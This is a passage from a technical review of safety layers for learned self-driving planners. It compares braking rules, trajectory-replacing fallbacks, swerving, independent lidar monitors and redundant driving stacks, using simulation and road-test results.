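Better release rules recovered most of the lost progress. In 67 scenes where the lead vehicle drove off, releasing the brake once the gap had grown by 0.5 m raised the mean score from 0.654 to 0.731. A threshold of 0.2 m would have scored 0.762, but the team kept the more cautious value.

If the map shows no lead vehicle, the car may creep forward by up to 3.5 m. Each time the car makes a new plan, a second small network must confirm that at least 8 m of road ahead is free, so the car never creeps beyond the confirmed stretch. Creeping raised the mean score of 541 standing starts from 0.539 to 0.686, and no scene scored lower. In tests on images from a standing car, the second network wrongly reported a free road in 3 of 1,334 frames with a vehicle within 5 m.

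The score probably overstates the harm of holding the car still and understates the benefit. Setting off a second late in town makes almost no difference over a whole journey. Waiting at a red light avoids a serious danger, but Gao and colleagues point out that AlpaSim's scorer ignores traffic lights, so waiting earns no direct credit.

### Standing in the way of traffic behind

A held car avoids hitting the traffic ahead but can be hit from behind. The vehicle behind ran into the held car in 76 scenes before the team added creeping, and in 39 scenes afterwards. The table above omits these crashes because they are not at-fault collisions.

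As with GatedVLA, most of them are probably a product of replayed traffic. *Argus* cites the same effect as one reason a cautious policy trained among reactive cars scored poorly in AlpaSim. The drop from 76 to 39 still shows that the car blocked its lane less often. Stopping for no visible reason on a fast road is dangerous, but these scenes can't show how often the car would be hit.

### Why the map misses the road edge

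The road guard acted in only 27 of 113 road exits. In most of the others, the map showed road where there was none, so the plan appeared to stay on the road.

LTF computes its map and its plan from the same camera features. If those features put the kerb 30 cm too far out, the plan can cross the real kerb while staying inside the predicted one. This is a common-cause failure, as when UniAD and RiskMonitor both miss the same object. Lim and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in AXE, whose trajectory filter also relies on the planner's own perception.

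Most of the errors are small. Shu and colleagues examined 69 road exits that remained with the first retrained decoder. In 11 of them, the car was on the human driver's path when it first counted as off the road, and in another 32 it was within 0.7 m of that path. The human had presumably stayed on the road, so some of the 11 may be errors in the mapped edge rather than bad driving. Early in the competition, NVIDIA also found that road-exit scoring had not been switched on for the nuPlan track and that the scoring algorithm had a fault.

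### Teaching the plan to keep its distance

The team's answer was to train the margin into the plan. They copied LTF's trajectory decoder, the last part of the network, which turns its internal features into a path. They then trained the copy with a penalty for coming too close to the road edge. For each point of the plan, the penalty is

max(0, 0.15 m − *d*)

where *d* is the distance from the car's outline to the edge, counted as negative if the car is over it. A plan that crosses the edge by 5 cm gets a penalty of 0.20, one that clears it by 10 cm gets 0.05, and one that clears it by 15 cm or more gets none. The true road edge comes from an accurate map that the network needs only during training. Other terms keep the new plan's length and end point close to the original's, so the network can't avoid the penalty by stopping.

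Training took less than half an hour on one graphics processor. In the 2,618 development scenes where the new decoder made at least half the plans, road exits fell from 101 to 42, and the median sideways shift was 11 cm.

Moving a car sideways could put it in the way of another vehicle, a risk that slowing down does not carry. An early version that was always active raised at-fault collisions from 5 to 9 in 1,198 scenes. GuardLTF therefore uses LTF's original plan at high speed, for the first plan of each scene, and for a short time after a vehicle has been close to the planned path. The final decoder also has a penalty for passing within 0.5 m of other road users, and its training includes 11,114 of the system's own simulated drives.

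The count of 45 incident scenes may be slightly optimistic, because the team could see the validation results while choosing most of the components. On 1,214 other scenes, from recordings that neither decoder had trained on, the final decoder had 16 incident scenes, compared with 12 for the first. Six small rules that the team wrote in response to particular incidents removed 10 incident scenes from the set containing those incidents, but none of the 25 in a further 1,791 scenes. Such rules may therefore do little to prevent other crashes.

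### First place for the simplest version

The challenge's hidden test had 1,000 scenes. The team entered four versions of GuardLTF, alongside the unmodified LTF.

| System | Capability score | Mean score | Distance per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF alone | 2444 | 0.9205 | 0.83 km |
| Lite: hold, release and road guard | 2573 | 0.9693 | 1.77 km |
| Four basic rules | 2548 | 0.9711 | 1.96 km |
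| With first decoder, better following and braking cap | 2552 | 0.9751 | 3.55 km |
| Full GuardLTF | 2535 | 0.9763 | 2.28 km |

The lite version won because NVIDIA ranked the entries by capability score, a statistical estimate of a policy's ability. The estimate is fitted to all entries together, much as some exams weight questions by difficulty. It can disagree with the mean score, on which the lite version came last of the four. The 95% intervals are about 300 points wide and the four versions are only 38 points apart, so their order could easily be due to chance.

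The distances per incident are just as uncertain. If the hidden scenes are about as long as the validation scenes, the whole test covers about 23 km. In that case, the full system had about 10 incidents, and the version with the longest distance per incident had about 6.

The winning version has no lead stop, so its first place is not evidence for emergency braking. The version with all four basic rules, which adds the lead stop, had a slightly higher mean score and perhaps one or two fewer incidents than the winning version.

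All four versions scored well above LTF alone on the hidden set, including the basic rules, which had lowered the score locally. Shu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The hidden set may contain fewer scenes in which a held car falls behind, or more in which LTF sets off too early.

A better-trained policy can reach similar scores without braking rules. *Argus*, a camera policy that learned to drive by trial and error in simulation, scored 0.959 on nuPlan-track scenes and drove 1.72 km per incident, though not on the same set of scenes.

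### What the rules cannot detect

The map that the rules use does not include cyclists. LTF may still slow down for a cyclist, because it plans from the camera images, but if it doesn't, the lead stop will not brake for the cyclist either. The rules could also release a held car when the vehicle ahead drives off and LTF's plan accelerates, even if a cyclist has stopped in between. The network that checks for free road might detect the cyclist, but it controls only the creeping.

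If one of the rule modules has an internal error, the system passes LTF's plan on unchanged, so a software fault also removes the protection. This keeps the car moving in a competition, but a safety layer on a real car would need a safer response, such as a controlled stop.

Of the 45 incident scenes left on the validation set, 38 are road exits, which braking would not prevent. Similar lateral failures dominated GatedVLA's remaining losses. The most common remaining collision is with a stationary vehicle at the edge of the planned path, the kind of off-centre obstacle that GatedVLA's narrow corridor also missed.

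All these results come from one planner in one simulator, and the team tuned the thresholds to that simulator and to plans made every half second. The 5-second scenes also limit what the tests can show, especially about braking. A needless stop affects at most one short scene, which ends before anyone can see whether the car gets going again. If a danger takes longer than 5 seconds to develop, such as a queue that comes into view 150 m ahead of a car moving at 20 m/s, the scene may end before the car has to brake.

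## SafetyNet and other layers that may do more than brake

SafetyNet, which engineers at Toyota's Woven Planet tested on San Francisco streets, can replace a learned planner's whole trajectory instead of just slowing the car along it. In simulation, its rule-based layer cut collisions by 95%. Those collisions include contact with the road edge, which braking alone would seldom prevent. A later version from the same company was much less effective.

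### How SafetyNet checks and replaces a plan

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that learned by imitation from 300 hours of human driving. The planner takes a detailed map, the state of the traffic lights and a list of detected road users as input, not camera images, so it isn't end-to-end.

A fallback layer checks every plan before the car follows it. It tests whether the car can physically carry out the plan, using limits on acceleration, curvature and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). It rejects plans that run a red light or stop sign, ignore another driver's right of way, or leave the drivable surface. It also rejects plans that overlap with the predicted positions of other road users, or that leave too little distance, TTC or time headway (the gap divided by the car's speed).

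If a plan fails any check, the layer generates alternatives that follow the lane and either hold a speed, hold a distance to the vehicle ahead, or make an emergency stop. From those that pass the same checks, it picks the one closest to the rejected plan. If the planner cuts a corner too tightly, for example, the layer can keep the car in its lane at the same speed, whereas braking alone would only slow the car as it went over the kerb.

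### What the 95% counts

Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in closed loop on 25-second scenes from 80 hours of recordings kept out of training. Other road users followed their recorded paths but could change speed to avoid a collision, so the car was less likely to be hit from behind than in AlpaSim.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
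| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 |

A "collision" here means coming within 5 cm of a road user, a static obstacle or the road boundary. The paper doesn't count these separately, but the first main cause it lists for using the fallback is a plan that leaves the drivable surface, so many of the prevented collisions may have been lateral failures. The small number of remaining collisions is also uncertain. If the car averaged 15 mph, it would have covered 1,200 miles in the 80 hours, with five or six collisions remaining.

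Passiveness, defined as driving at least 5 m/s slower than the recorded human while behind the human's position, rose by 29.5%. Vitelli and colleagues consider this a necessary trade-off. Uncomfortable braking fell, which shows how rough the learned planner was on its own.

SafetyNet's rule-based layer kept most kinds of event rare even with planners that were trained on less than 50 hours of driving and crashed far more often without it. Vitelli and colleagues see this as a way to test immature planners safely. But the rule-based trajectories probably did much of the driving in those runs. Running the rule-based planner alone would have shown how much the learned planner contributed.

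The simulation runs on recorded detections, so it leaves out any pedestrian the sensors missed and can't show what happens when the car fails to detect something. Even with these detections, the layer had gaps. In one failed run, the planner had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer had no rule about staying clear of lane boundaries, and by then no alternative left a comfortable distance.

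### On the road in San Francisco

The team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The car merged, yielded to pedestrians and moved around parked cars. The fallback layer controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time, so it functioned much more like a regular part of the driving system than a last resort.

This shows that the system could operate in dense traffic, but not how safe it was. Vitelli and colleagues don't report a crash rate or how often the safety drivers stepped in. Also, 150 miles is far too short for a statistical comparison with human drivers.

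### Weaker results in a later version

A year later, Pini, Perone and colleagues, also at Woven Planet, had no access to the original fallback layer, so they built their own version for *Safe Real-World Autonomous Driving by Learning to Predict and Plan* (2022). They compared it with a new system, SafePathNet, over about 580 simulated miles.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer | SafePathNet |
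|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 71 | 42 | 44 |
| Close calls | 116 | 75 | 87 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 45 | 284 | 69 |
| Passiveness | 85 | 737 | 133 |

The layer cut contacts by 41%, less than the original layer's 95%. The 95% confidence intervals for contacts overlap (28 to 63 with the layer, 52 to 97 without). The effect is probably smaller partly because these contacts don't include the road boundary, and the planner and thresholds may also have differed. Uncomfortable braking rose sixfold, whereas the original layer reduced it, so the side effects seem to depend heavily on how engineers build and tune the layer.

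Pini and colleagues argue that hand-written fallback trajectories don't improve with more data, so they limit how good the whole system can become. SafePathNet uses a network to generate several trajectories, each with a probability, and penalises those that overlap the most likely paths of other road users. It had about as few contacts as the fallback layer, with much less needless slowing. But it works only if at least one of the generated trajectories is safe, and there may be none if the network never learned to stop for an obstacle.

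*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a system developed at Motional, another self-driving company. DriveIRL avoids this problem by using rules to generate its candidates, which are 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A filter removes the unsafe ones, and a network trained on human driving chooses among the rest.

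The filter assumes that the car follows a candidate for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while the vehicle ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s². The gap must never fall below 1.5 m. If both vehicles are moving at 15 m/s, a candidate that holds its speed needs a gap of about 29 m, or slightly more because braking builds up gradually. The filter therefore starts to slow the car long before an emergency.

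In simulation, the filter lowered the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001 but slightly reduced comfort and progress. On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where the test rules required it, for example at construction zones. Two takeovers are too few to show that the filter caused the difference.

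### When steering beats braking

None of these systems is designed mainly to swerve, although steering can sometimes avoid a collision after it is too late to stop. Leaving out the reaction delay, which affects both manoeuvres, a car that brakes at *a* must start at a TTC of *v*/(2*a*) to stop before a standing obstacle. At 20 m/s and 8 m/s², this is 1.25 s, or 25 m. Moving sideways by a distance *y* at a sideways acceleration *a*_lat takes

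*t* = √(2*y*/*a*_lat)

at any speed. Moving 2 m, roughly the width of a car, at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 s, during which the car covers 18 m. Between 25 m and 18 m from the obstacle, the car can no longer stop but can still steer around it.

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.6 s (6 m) | 0.9 s (9 m) |
| 20 m/s | 1.25 s (25 m) | 0.9 s (18 m) |
| 30 m/s | 1.9 s (56 m) | 0.9 s (27 m) |

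Braking and steering can start equally late and still avoid a collision at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. Braking can start later if the obstacle is moving in the same direction. A car at 30 m/s approaching one at 20 m/s closes at only 10 m/s, so it can still avoid a collision by braking when it is too late to steer. Swerving is mainly useful against stationary or very slow obstacles on fast roads.

The calculation overstates the advantage of steering, because the car is still moving sideways at 4.5 m/s after it has moved 2 m. Stopping that sideways motion takes another 0.9 s and another 2 m, so the car ends up 4 m to the side, more than the width of most lanes. If only 2 m is free, the car has to begin straightening halfway through. The manoeuvre then takes 1.26 s, and steering needs less distance than braking only above about 20 m/s.

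Braking mainly requires knowing what is ahead on the planned path. Swerving also requires free space beside the car, and sensors that can reliably confirm where the road ends and whether anyone is alongside, oncoming or approaching from behind. In the 1.8 s needed to swerve and straighten, a vehicle behind in the next lane that is 10 m/s faster gains 18 m, and GatedVLA's single front camera couldn't see it.

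A layer that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there may also steer the car into real traffic, whereas braking by mistake slows the car in its own lane. Collisions rose with an early version of GuardLTF's retrained decoder, which showed that even small sideways corrections carry some of this risk.

### Lane changes as a safeguard

*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) tests a policy-adaptive safeguard on a simulated motorway. The safeguard has one version that only brakes and another that can also change lanes. Several times in each drive, it simulates possible futures up to 9 seconds ahead, first with the driving policy in control and then with other actions. It intervenes only if another action looks safer than the policy by a set margin.

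The team compared it with two fixed rules. One, based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), brakes whenever the gap would be too short if the vehicle ahead braked fully. The other can also change lanes, but assumes worst-case behavior from the surrounding vehicles. Each safeguard supervised the same simple car-following formula in 15,000 runs of up to 30 seconds, among deliberately aggressive drivers.

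| Safeguard | Allowed actions | Collisions | Hard brakes | Interventions per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSS rule | Brake | 61 | 666 | 92.6 |
| Adaptive | Brake | 54 | 420 | 58.3 |
| Worst-case rule | Brake, change lane | 66 | 687 | 96.3 |
| Adaptive | Brake, change lane | 43 | 28 | 51.0 |

Allowing lane changes didn't help the worst-case rule, which almost never classified one as safe. The adaptive safeguard often changed lanes and had 11 fewer collisions than its brake-only version, but that difference could be due to chance. Hard braking fell much more clearly, from 420 to 28.

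These lane changes take about 4.5 s each, so the safeguard avoids danger by leaving the lane early rather than swerving at the last second. This requires a good view of the traffic behind, and Cao and colleagues assume that the car can observe every vehicle within 100 m. They also limit braking to 4 m/s², half of what a car can manage on a dry road, which puts the brake-only versions at a disadvantage. Because the car-following formula isn't a learned driving policy, the experiment provides little evidence of how well such a safeguard would handle a neural network's mistakes.

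### A shield and an emergency brake in a car park

A shield checks each action a controller proposes against a model of what could happen next, and replaces any it finds unsafe. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) compared a shield with an emergency brake in simulated automated parking, where a learned controller followed a planned route among pedestrians.

The shield's model gives probabilities for how the car and a pedestrian will move. The shield allows an action if the action's chance of avoiding a collision is at least a set fraction of the best action's chance. For example, if the best action has a 90% chance and the fraction is 0.95, any action with at least an 85.5% chance passes. Because the threshold is relative, the shield can allow a dangerous action when every option is bad.

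Cano Córdoba tested the shield, an emergency brake triggered by TTC, and the two together in 20 arrangements of pedestrians, running each for 20 seconds. When the shield and the emergency brake disagreed, the brake took priority.

| Average | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | – |
| Brake pedal use (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
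| Jerk | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |
| Distance to pedestrian | 4.20 m | 3.95 m | 4.07 m |

The shield alone gave the smoothest ride on average, though the results varied widely between arrangements. With both layers on, the emergency brake acted less than half as often, but the car used its brake pedal the most and stayed furthest from its goal. Adding layers can make a car overcautious even if each one works well by itself.

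The experiment can't show which layer is safer, because Cano Córdoba gives no collision counts. It also doesn't test steering, since this shield can override only the throttle and brake. Cano Córdoba notes that steering gently would avoid some pedestrians more efficiently than braking.

### Changing the driving style

A layer can also make the car drive more cautiously without replacing its plan. *Context-aware Risk Assessment and Its Application in Autonomous Driving* (Tian and Shi, 2025) presents the Context-aware Risk Index, which scores the danger from each nearby vehicle using its direction, its approach and the car's own speed. One term is e^(−TTC), where TTC is the time to collision in seconds. It rises from 0.05 at 3 s to 0.37 at 1 s. The software combines the scores, finds the direction of greatest risk, and adjusts the throttle, brake and steering by switching between aggressive,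 neutral and conservative driving.

Tian and Shi added the index to TransFuser++, an end-to-end planner, and ran 220 dangerous scenarios in the CARLA simulator. Vehicle collisions per kilometre fell by 19%, from 2.99 to 2.42, and vehicle collisions per route fell by 16%, from 0.38 to 0.32. Average jerk fell by 20%. The index added only 3.6 milliseconds to each decision.

That is a useful gain for such a small addition, but most of the collisions remained. Tian and Shi didn't test the brake and steering adjustments separately, so the 19% isn't evidence that steering helps. In one of their examples, a vehicle closing in from behind raised the index as the car approached a stop sign, and the car braked harder. It avoided a crash at the junction that followed, but braking harder because someone is close behind could cause a rear-end collision.

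### Braking for the vehicle behind

*How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) simulates three vehicles in a line to find how the middle one should brake when the first makes an emergency stop. The vehicles share their speeds, positions and braking limits by radio. A small neural network, trained by trial and error, controls the middle vehicle, with a formula as backup. The software uses whichever it predicts will do less total harm, measured from the squared impact speeds and the vehicles' masses.

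In 10,000 random cases, braking as hard as possible led to a collision 93.91% of the time. The backup formula, which picks one constant deceleration, lowered this to 85.2%, and combining it with the network lowered it to about 59%. Average harm fell by 83% compared with full braking.

The high collision rates follow from the set-up. The vehicles travel at 18 to 22 m/s with gaps of only 5 to 10 m, less than 0.6 s apart. The middle vehicle can brake at 7 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay, and the last at only 6 m/s² after 0.8 s. If both start at 20 m/s and brake fully, the last vehicle needs nearly 11 m more to stop, which is more than the largest gap, so it always hits the middle one. The middle vehicle can brake more gently, using some of the space in front to give the last vehicle more room. But when all three start at 20 m/s, it cannot prevent every collision unless the two gaps add up to at least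 16 m.

At an ordinary following distance of 30 m, full braking would cause no such crash. The result matters mainly for closely spaced convoys and tailgating. It also depends on knowing how well the vehicle behind can brake, which is information an ordinary emergency brake doesn't have. The study assumes perfect measurements and doesn't involve a learned driving policy that has failed to brake.

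### Argus: speed control and rerouting

*Argus*, a 2025 safety framework from Fudan University unrelated to the driving policy of the same name, offers the most direct comparison between controlling speed and changing the path. It has its own camera-based perception network and predicts movements up to 3 seconds ahead. It takes over from the planner if it finds a danger in most of the last few checks, and returns control after 20 clear checks in a row. It also takes over if the car gets stuck. While in control, it plans a route around static obstacles and sets the speed with a car-following formula.

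The team tested it with three end-to-end planners on 220 CARLA routes. One version used the simulator's exact positions in place of the perception network.

| Planner | Collisions per km, alone | With Argus | With Argus and exact positions | Stalls per km, alone | With Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 0.64 |
| UniAD | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 | 2.30 | 0.61 |
| VAD | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 | 3.11 | 0.92 |

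Argus roughly halved the collisions and removed most of the stalls. In a smaller test on 10 routes, the researchers separated its two main parts, rerouting and extra speed control. With a baseline formula that adjusted speed only for the nearest vehicle ahead, UniAD had 12.32 collisions per kilometre and VAD had 8.20. Rerouting alone lowered these to 8.93 and 7.77. The extra speed control, which also slowed the car for obstacles, stop lines and anyone on a collision course, lowered both to zero, but only rerouting eliminated the stalls. TCP did best with both parts, at 1.00 collision per kilometre compared with 3.30 for speed control alone.

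Ten routes is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that slowing down provided most of the protection against collisions, while the new path mainly got the car moving again.

Argus also acts too often for ordinary roads. On routes full of staged hazards, its recall was 94% but its precision was only 64%, and precision would fall sharply where danger is rare. Its monitor took about 365 milliseconds per frame. If it had to complete four checks in sequence before taking over, the takeover would be delayed by about a second and a half in a real car.

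### How much authority a safety layer should have

The argument for a layer that does more than brake is that many failures don't involve an obstacle ahead. Lateral failures made up more than half of the failures in all five planners that Gao and colleagues tested, and braking can't steer a car back into its lane. SafetyNet's results support this argument, but the size of the benefit is unclear without a breakdown of its collisions. Argus also supports it, because a car that only brakes can remain stuck in a dangerous place.

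One argument for a simple brake is that engineers can check it more thoroughly. Its decision may depend on little more than a gap and a closing speed, and it has only one kind of action to test. A layer that replaces the path also depends on predictions, a map or road-edge estimate, and a second planner, any of which can be wrong. The Argus team offers a formal safety guarantee that assumes accurate perception and dynamics, yet about four collisions per kilometre remained even with exact positions. Pini and colleagues also measured a sharp rise in passiveness, which shows how much a complex fallback can disrupt normal driving. The three-vehicle experiment shows that a simple brake can cause harm too, but its main risk is a collision from behind.

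The evidence favours giving the safety layer more control in small steps. SafetyNet's alternatives keep the car within its own lane, which addresses some lateral failures without requiring an empty adjacent lane. An emergency swerve out of the lane needs much better sensing, and none of these experiments tests one on a real road.

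## Separate braking channels with their own sensors or software

Most of the safety layers described so far share sensors or software with the policy they protect. GatedVLA's brake uses the same front camera, and RiskMonitor reads the planner's internal features. A braking channel with its own sensor and software could detect an obstacle that the policy missed. NeFiMMORE, a monitor for an experimental car at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, has its own lidar and computer and can brake the car. In simulation, it braked in almost every avoidable collision with a braking lead vehicle, but in only three quarters of those with crossing traffic.

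### What the monitor shares with the main system

The main driving system uses a roof-mounted lidar, cameras, radar and satellite positioning. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* that the roof lidar can miss objects close to the car, so the monitor's own lidar sits low at the front. Lidar measures distance directly, so it doesn't need the flat-ground assumption behind GatedVLA's estimates. The monitor also treats anything large enough as an obstacle without having to recognise what it is, which should include a fallen load.

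The main system sends the monitor its planned trajectory, and the monitor sends back a warning or a brake command. The monitor needs the plan to determine which objects are in the way, and this is its one remaining dependence on the main system. If the plan is out of date, or the car doesn't follow it, the monitor checks the wrong strip of road. It also can't detect that a plan leaves the road unless something solid stands there.

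The monitor turns the plan into a corridor, the area the car's body will sweep before it can stop. In a turn, the outer front corner swings wider than the rear of the car. Suppose a car is 1.8 m wide, its front bumper is 3.7 m ahead of the rear axle, and the middle of that axle follows a circle with an 8 m radius. The outer front corner then reaches 9.6 m from the circle's center, about 0.7 m further than the outer rear corner.

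Pan and colleagues tested the corridor in simulation by placing a cylinder 0.7 m wide at its outer edge, on a straight road and in turns with radii of 6 to 26 m. The car drove at up to 30 km/h. With the full corridor, the monitor always detected the cylinder in time to stop. With a simpler parallelogram, it always detected the cylinder, but too late to prevent a collision in 36.1% of trials. With a strip traced by the rear corners alone, it missed the cylinder altogether in 57.7% of trials. Every trial was on a collision course, so the test doesn't show how often the wider corridor would cause false activations.

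### Three ways to trigger the brake

The monitor groups the lidar points inside the corridor into objects and tracks them at ten scans a second. It brakes if any one of three conditions is met.

| Condition | What must be true | Scans in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric gate | An object is within stopping distance, and the monitor has no stable track of it yet | 2, or 1 if the object is very close and blocks much of the corridor |
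| Last-feasible-brake gate | The object will still be in the corridor when the car arrives, and braking can't wait | 3 |
| Combined score | Neither gate applies, but the partial evidence from position and timing together is strong | 2 |

The geometric gate covers the first moments after an object appears, when the monitor has an estimate of its position but not yet its speed. The gate no longer applies once the monitor has a stable track of the object.

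The last-feasible-brake gate treats a scan as urgent if either of two conditions is met. The first is that the time left before full braking would be too late is no longer than the brakes' own delay plus a buffer. The second is that the required deceleration reaches the most the brakes can deliver, which Pan and colleagues set at 7.5 m/s².

The third condition combines a position score *G* and a timing score *T*, both between 0 and 1:

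combined score = 1 − (1 − *G*)(1 − *T*)

The car brakes if the combined score reaches 0.89 and the object will still be in the way when the car arrives. Scores of 0.6 and 0.75 are each below the threshold, but they combine to 0.90.

Waiting for consecutive scans keeps a single noisy measurement from stopping the car. Suppose noise alone met a condition in one scan out of 100, independently each time. A monitor that reacted to single scans would brake needlessly about every 10 seconds, while one that needed three in a row would do so about once in 28 hours. Errors that persist, such as a reflection that stays in place, would still cause needless braking. Waiting for the third scan also takes 0.2 s, in which a car at 30 km/h travels 1.7 m, a significant addition to the 4.6 m it needs to stop under full braking.

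### Two simulation campaigns

Pan and colleagues tested the braking rule in 200,000 random encounters with a braking vehicle ahead and 200,000 with a target crossing the car's path. The car moved at 3 to 30 km/h. The vehicle ahead was up to 15 m away and braked at 3 to 7.5 m/s². The crossing target was roughly the size of a pedestrian and moved at 0.5 to 3 m/s.

An encounter counts as harmless if the car and the other object would not collide even without braking. Otherwise, a second simulation tests whether an ideal reaction could have prevented the collision. Here the car brakes as soon as the lead vehicle does, or at the first scan in which the crossing target overlaps the corridor. If they still collide, the collision counts as unavoidable.

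| | Braking lead vehicle | Crossing target |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable collisions | 59,690 | 93,840 |
| Avoidable collisions | 140,292 | 34,663 |
| Avoidable, monitor braked | 140,217 | 26,276 |
| Avoidable, monitor did not brake | 75 | 8,387 |
| Harmless encounters | 18 | 71,497 |
| Harmless, monitor braked | 4 | 799 |

Recall is 99.95% for lead vehicles and 75.8% for crossing targets. Both figures count a brake command as a success even if it came too late to prevent a collision.

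In the 75 misses with a lead vehicle, the car slowly approached a vehicle that had already stopped, and neither measure of urgency reached its threshold before contact. There were 4 false activations in 18 harmless encounters, but with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 48%. The 18 encounters also don't represent ordinary driving behind another car. Without braking, the car keeps a constant speed towards a vehicle that stops, so nearly every encounter ends in a collision. The exceptions are probably very slow cars that hadn't reached the lead vehicle when the 60-second simulation ended.

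### Why crossing traffic is harder

In the lead-vehicle campaign, the other vehicle is in the corridor from the start, and the monitor already has a stable track of it. The monitor ignores everything outside the corridor, so it first detects a crossing target at the corridor's edge. It has no valid speed for the target during the first two scans, and the geometric gate has closed by the fourth.

From then on, the monitor has to predict whether the target will still be in the way when the car arrives. A person walking at 1.5 m/s clears a 2 m corridor in about 1.6 s, so braking for everyone in the corridor would often stop the car for people who would have been clear in time. Pan and colleagues chose settings that keep such stops rare but accept more missed activations. They expect the main system to handle any crossing visible to it for several scans.

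The brake commands also came late, on average 0.35 s before the collision would have happened. The simulated brakes took 0.2 s to respond, so a car moving at 16 km/h would reach the target only about 2 km/h slower. Even slight slowing may let a pedestrian get clear, and many commands may have come earlier than the average. Still, some of the 26,276 encounters in which the monitor braked may have ended in contact, and Pan and colleagues don't report how many did.

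The false activation rate of 1.1% is much better established here because it is based on more than 71,000 harmless encounters. How often the monitor would brake needlessly on a road depends on how often people cross just ahead of the car. With a hypothetical ten such crossings an hour, it would do so about once every nine hours. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, gives an illustrative target of one false emergency braking at high speed per 10,000 hours. False activations at low speed are less dangerous, but the rate in the example is more than 1,000 times this target. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, three times the target interval.

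Neither campaign included a real lidar, a learned driving policy or traffic behind the car. The simulation supplied the braking rule with object positions that had artificial noise added. The results therefore can't show whether the monitor catches the dangers that a policy tends to miss, and catching those dangers is the main reason for a separate channel.

### Choosing among several channels

NeFiMMORE can only brake, so its request can override the main system. A car with several channels that can each drive needs an arbiter to select which one controls it. *The Safety Shell* (2023), by Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, proposes an arbiter that combines an order of preference among the channels with the last safe intervention time, the latest moment at which switching channels can still avoid the danger.

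Suppose the preferred channel is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry that only the backup has detected. By the earlier stopping-distance formula, the backup can stop the car if it takes over at least 1.65 s before impact. The arbiter can leave the preferred channel in control until shortly before then. If that channel detects the lorry in the meantime and brakes, the arbiter does not need to switch.

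In simulation, this design was at least as safe as existing architectures for the same purpose. A third channel that checked the planned motion helped when several weaknesses appeared at once. The benefit of a third channel is easy to see in a simple calculation. Suppose each channel misses 1% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations, and all these errors are independent:

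| Rule for braking | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two channels | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two channels | 2% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three channels | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two channels, any rule for combining their outputs that reduces missed braking increases false braking, and vice versa. A majority vote among three channels can reduce both, but two channels that fail in the same situation can outvote the correct one.

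Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, point out that a car with redundant channels must still determine which one is right. Their system runs several object-detection networks and excludes any whose output differs strongly from the others. If an anomaly monitor finds an object unlike those in the training data, the system switches to a simpler method that uses no machine learning. This method groups lidar points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. It helps only if the monitor detects that the scene is unfamiliar.

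Hanselaar and colleagues leave false alarms and deadlock for future work. A deadlock could occur, for example, if each channel classified the other's plan as unsafe, leaving the car stopped in traffic.

### NVIDIA's parallel driving stacks

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software runs two channels in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car supervised by a human driver. According to NVIDIA's product page, an end-to-end system running its Alpamayo model drives alongside a conventional stack with safety-certified perception and planning. NVIDIA also lists emergency braking and evasive steering as features of the software. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the conventional stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

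NVIDIA executives have described the choice between the stacks in two ways. Chief executive Jensen Huang said in a January 2026 speech that a "policy and safety evaluator" lets Alpamayo drive when confidence is high and otherwise returns control to the conventional stack (Rev, *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, 2026). Ralf Herrtwich, a senior director of automotive software, told the industry newsletter DVN (2026) that the conventional stack checks the AI's proposed trajectories and filters out unsafe ones.

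These may be two descriptions of the same mechanism, but a confidence check can miss a bad plan when the network is confidently wrong, while a trajectory check can miss a collision with something the conventional stack hasn't detected. The public descriptions don't explain how NVIDIA sets the thresholds or how the conventional stack takes over mid-manoeuvre.

Herrtwich also gave what appears to be the only public figure for how often the conventional stack intervenes. He estimated that it filters "perhaps 2 per cent" and expected this to fall to 0.2% after a few versions, but he didn't say 2% of what. If he meant trips, the stack would intervene in one trip out of 50. If he meant individual plans, and the AI made two a second, the stack would reject one about every 25 seconds. If he meant driving time, the stack would control the car for 72 seconds of every hour. SafetyNet's fallback layer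 controlled its car for 7.9% of the driving time.

Even with a clear unit, a falling rate wouldn't prove that the car was getting safer. The AI could be proposing fewer dangerous plans, or the filter could be missing more of them.

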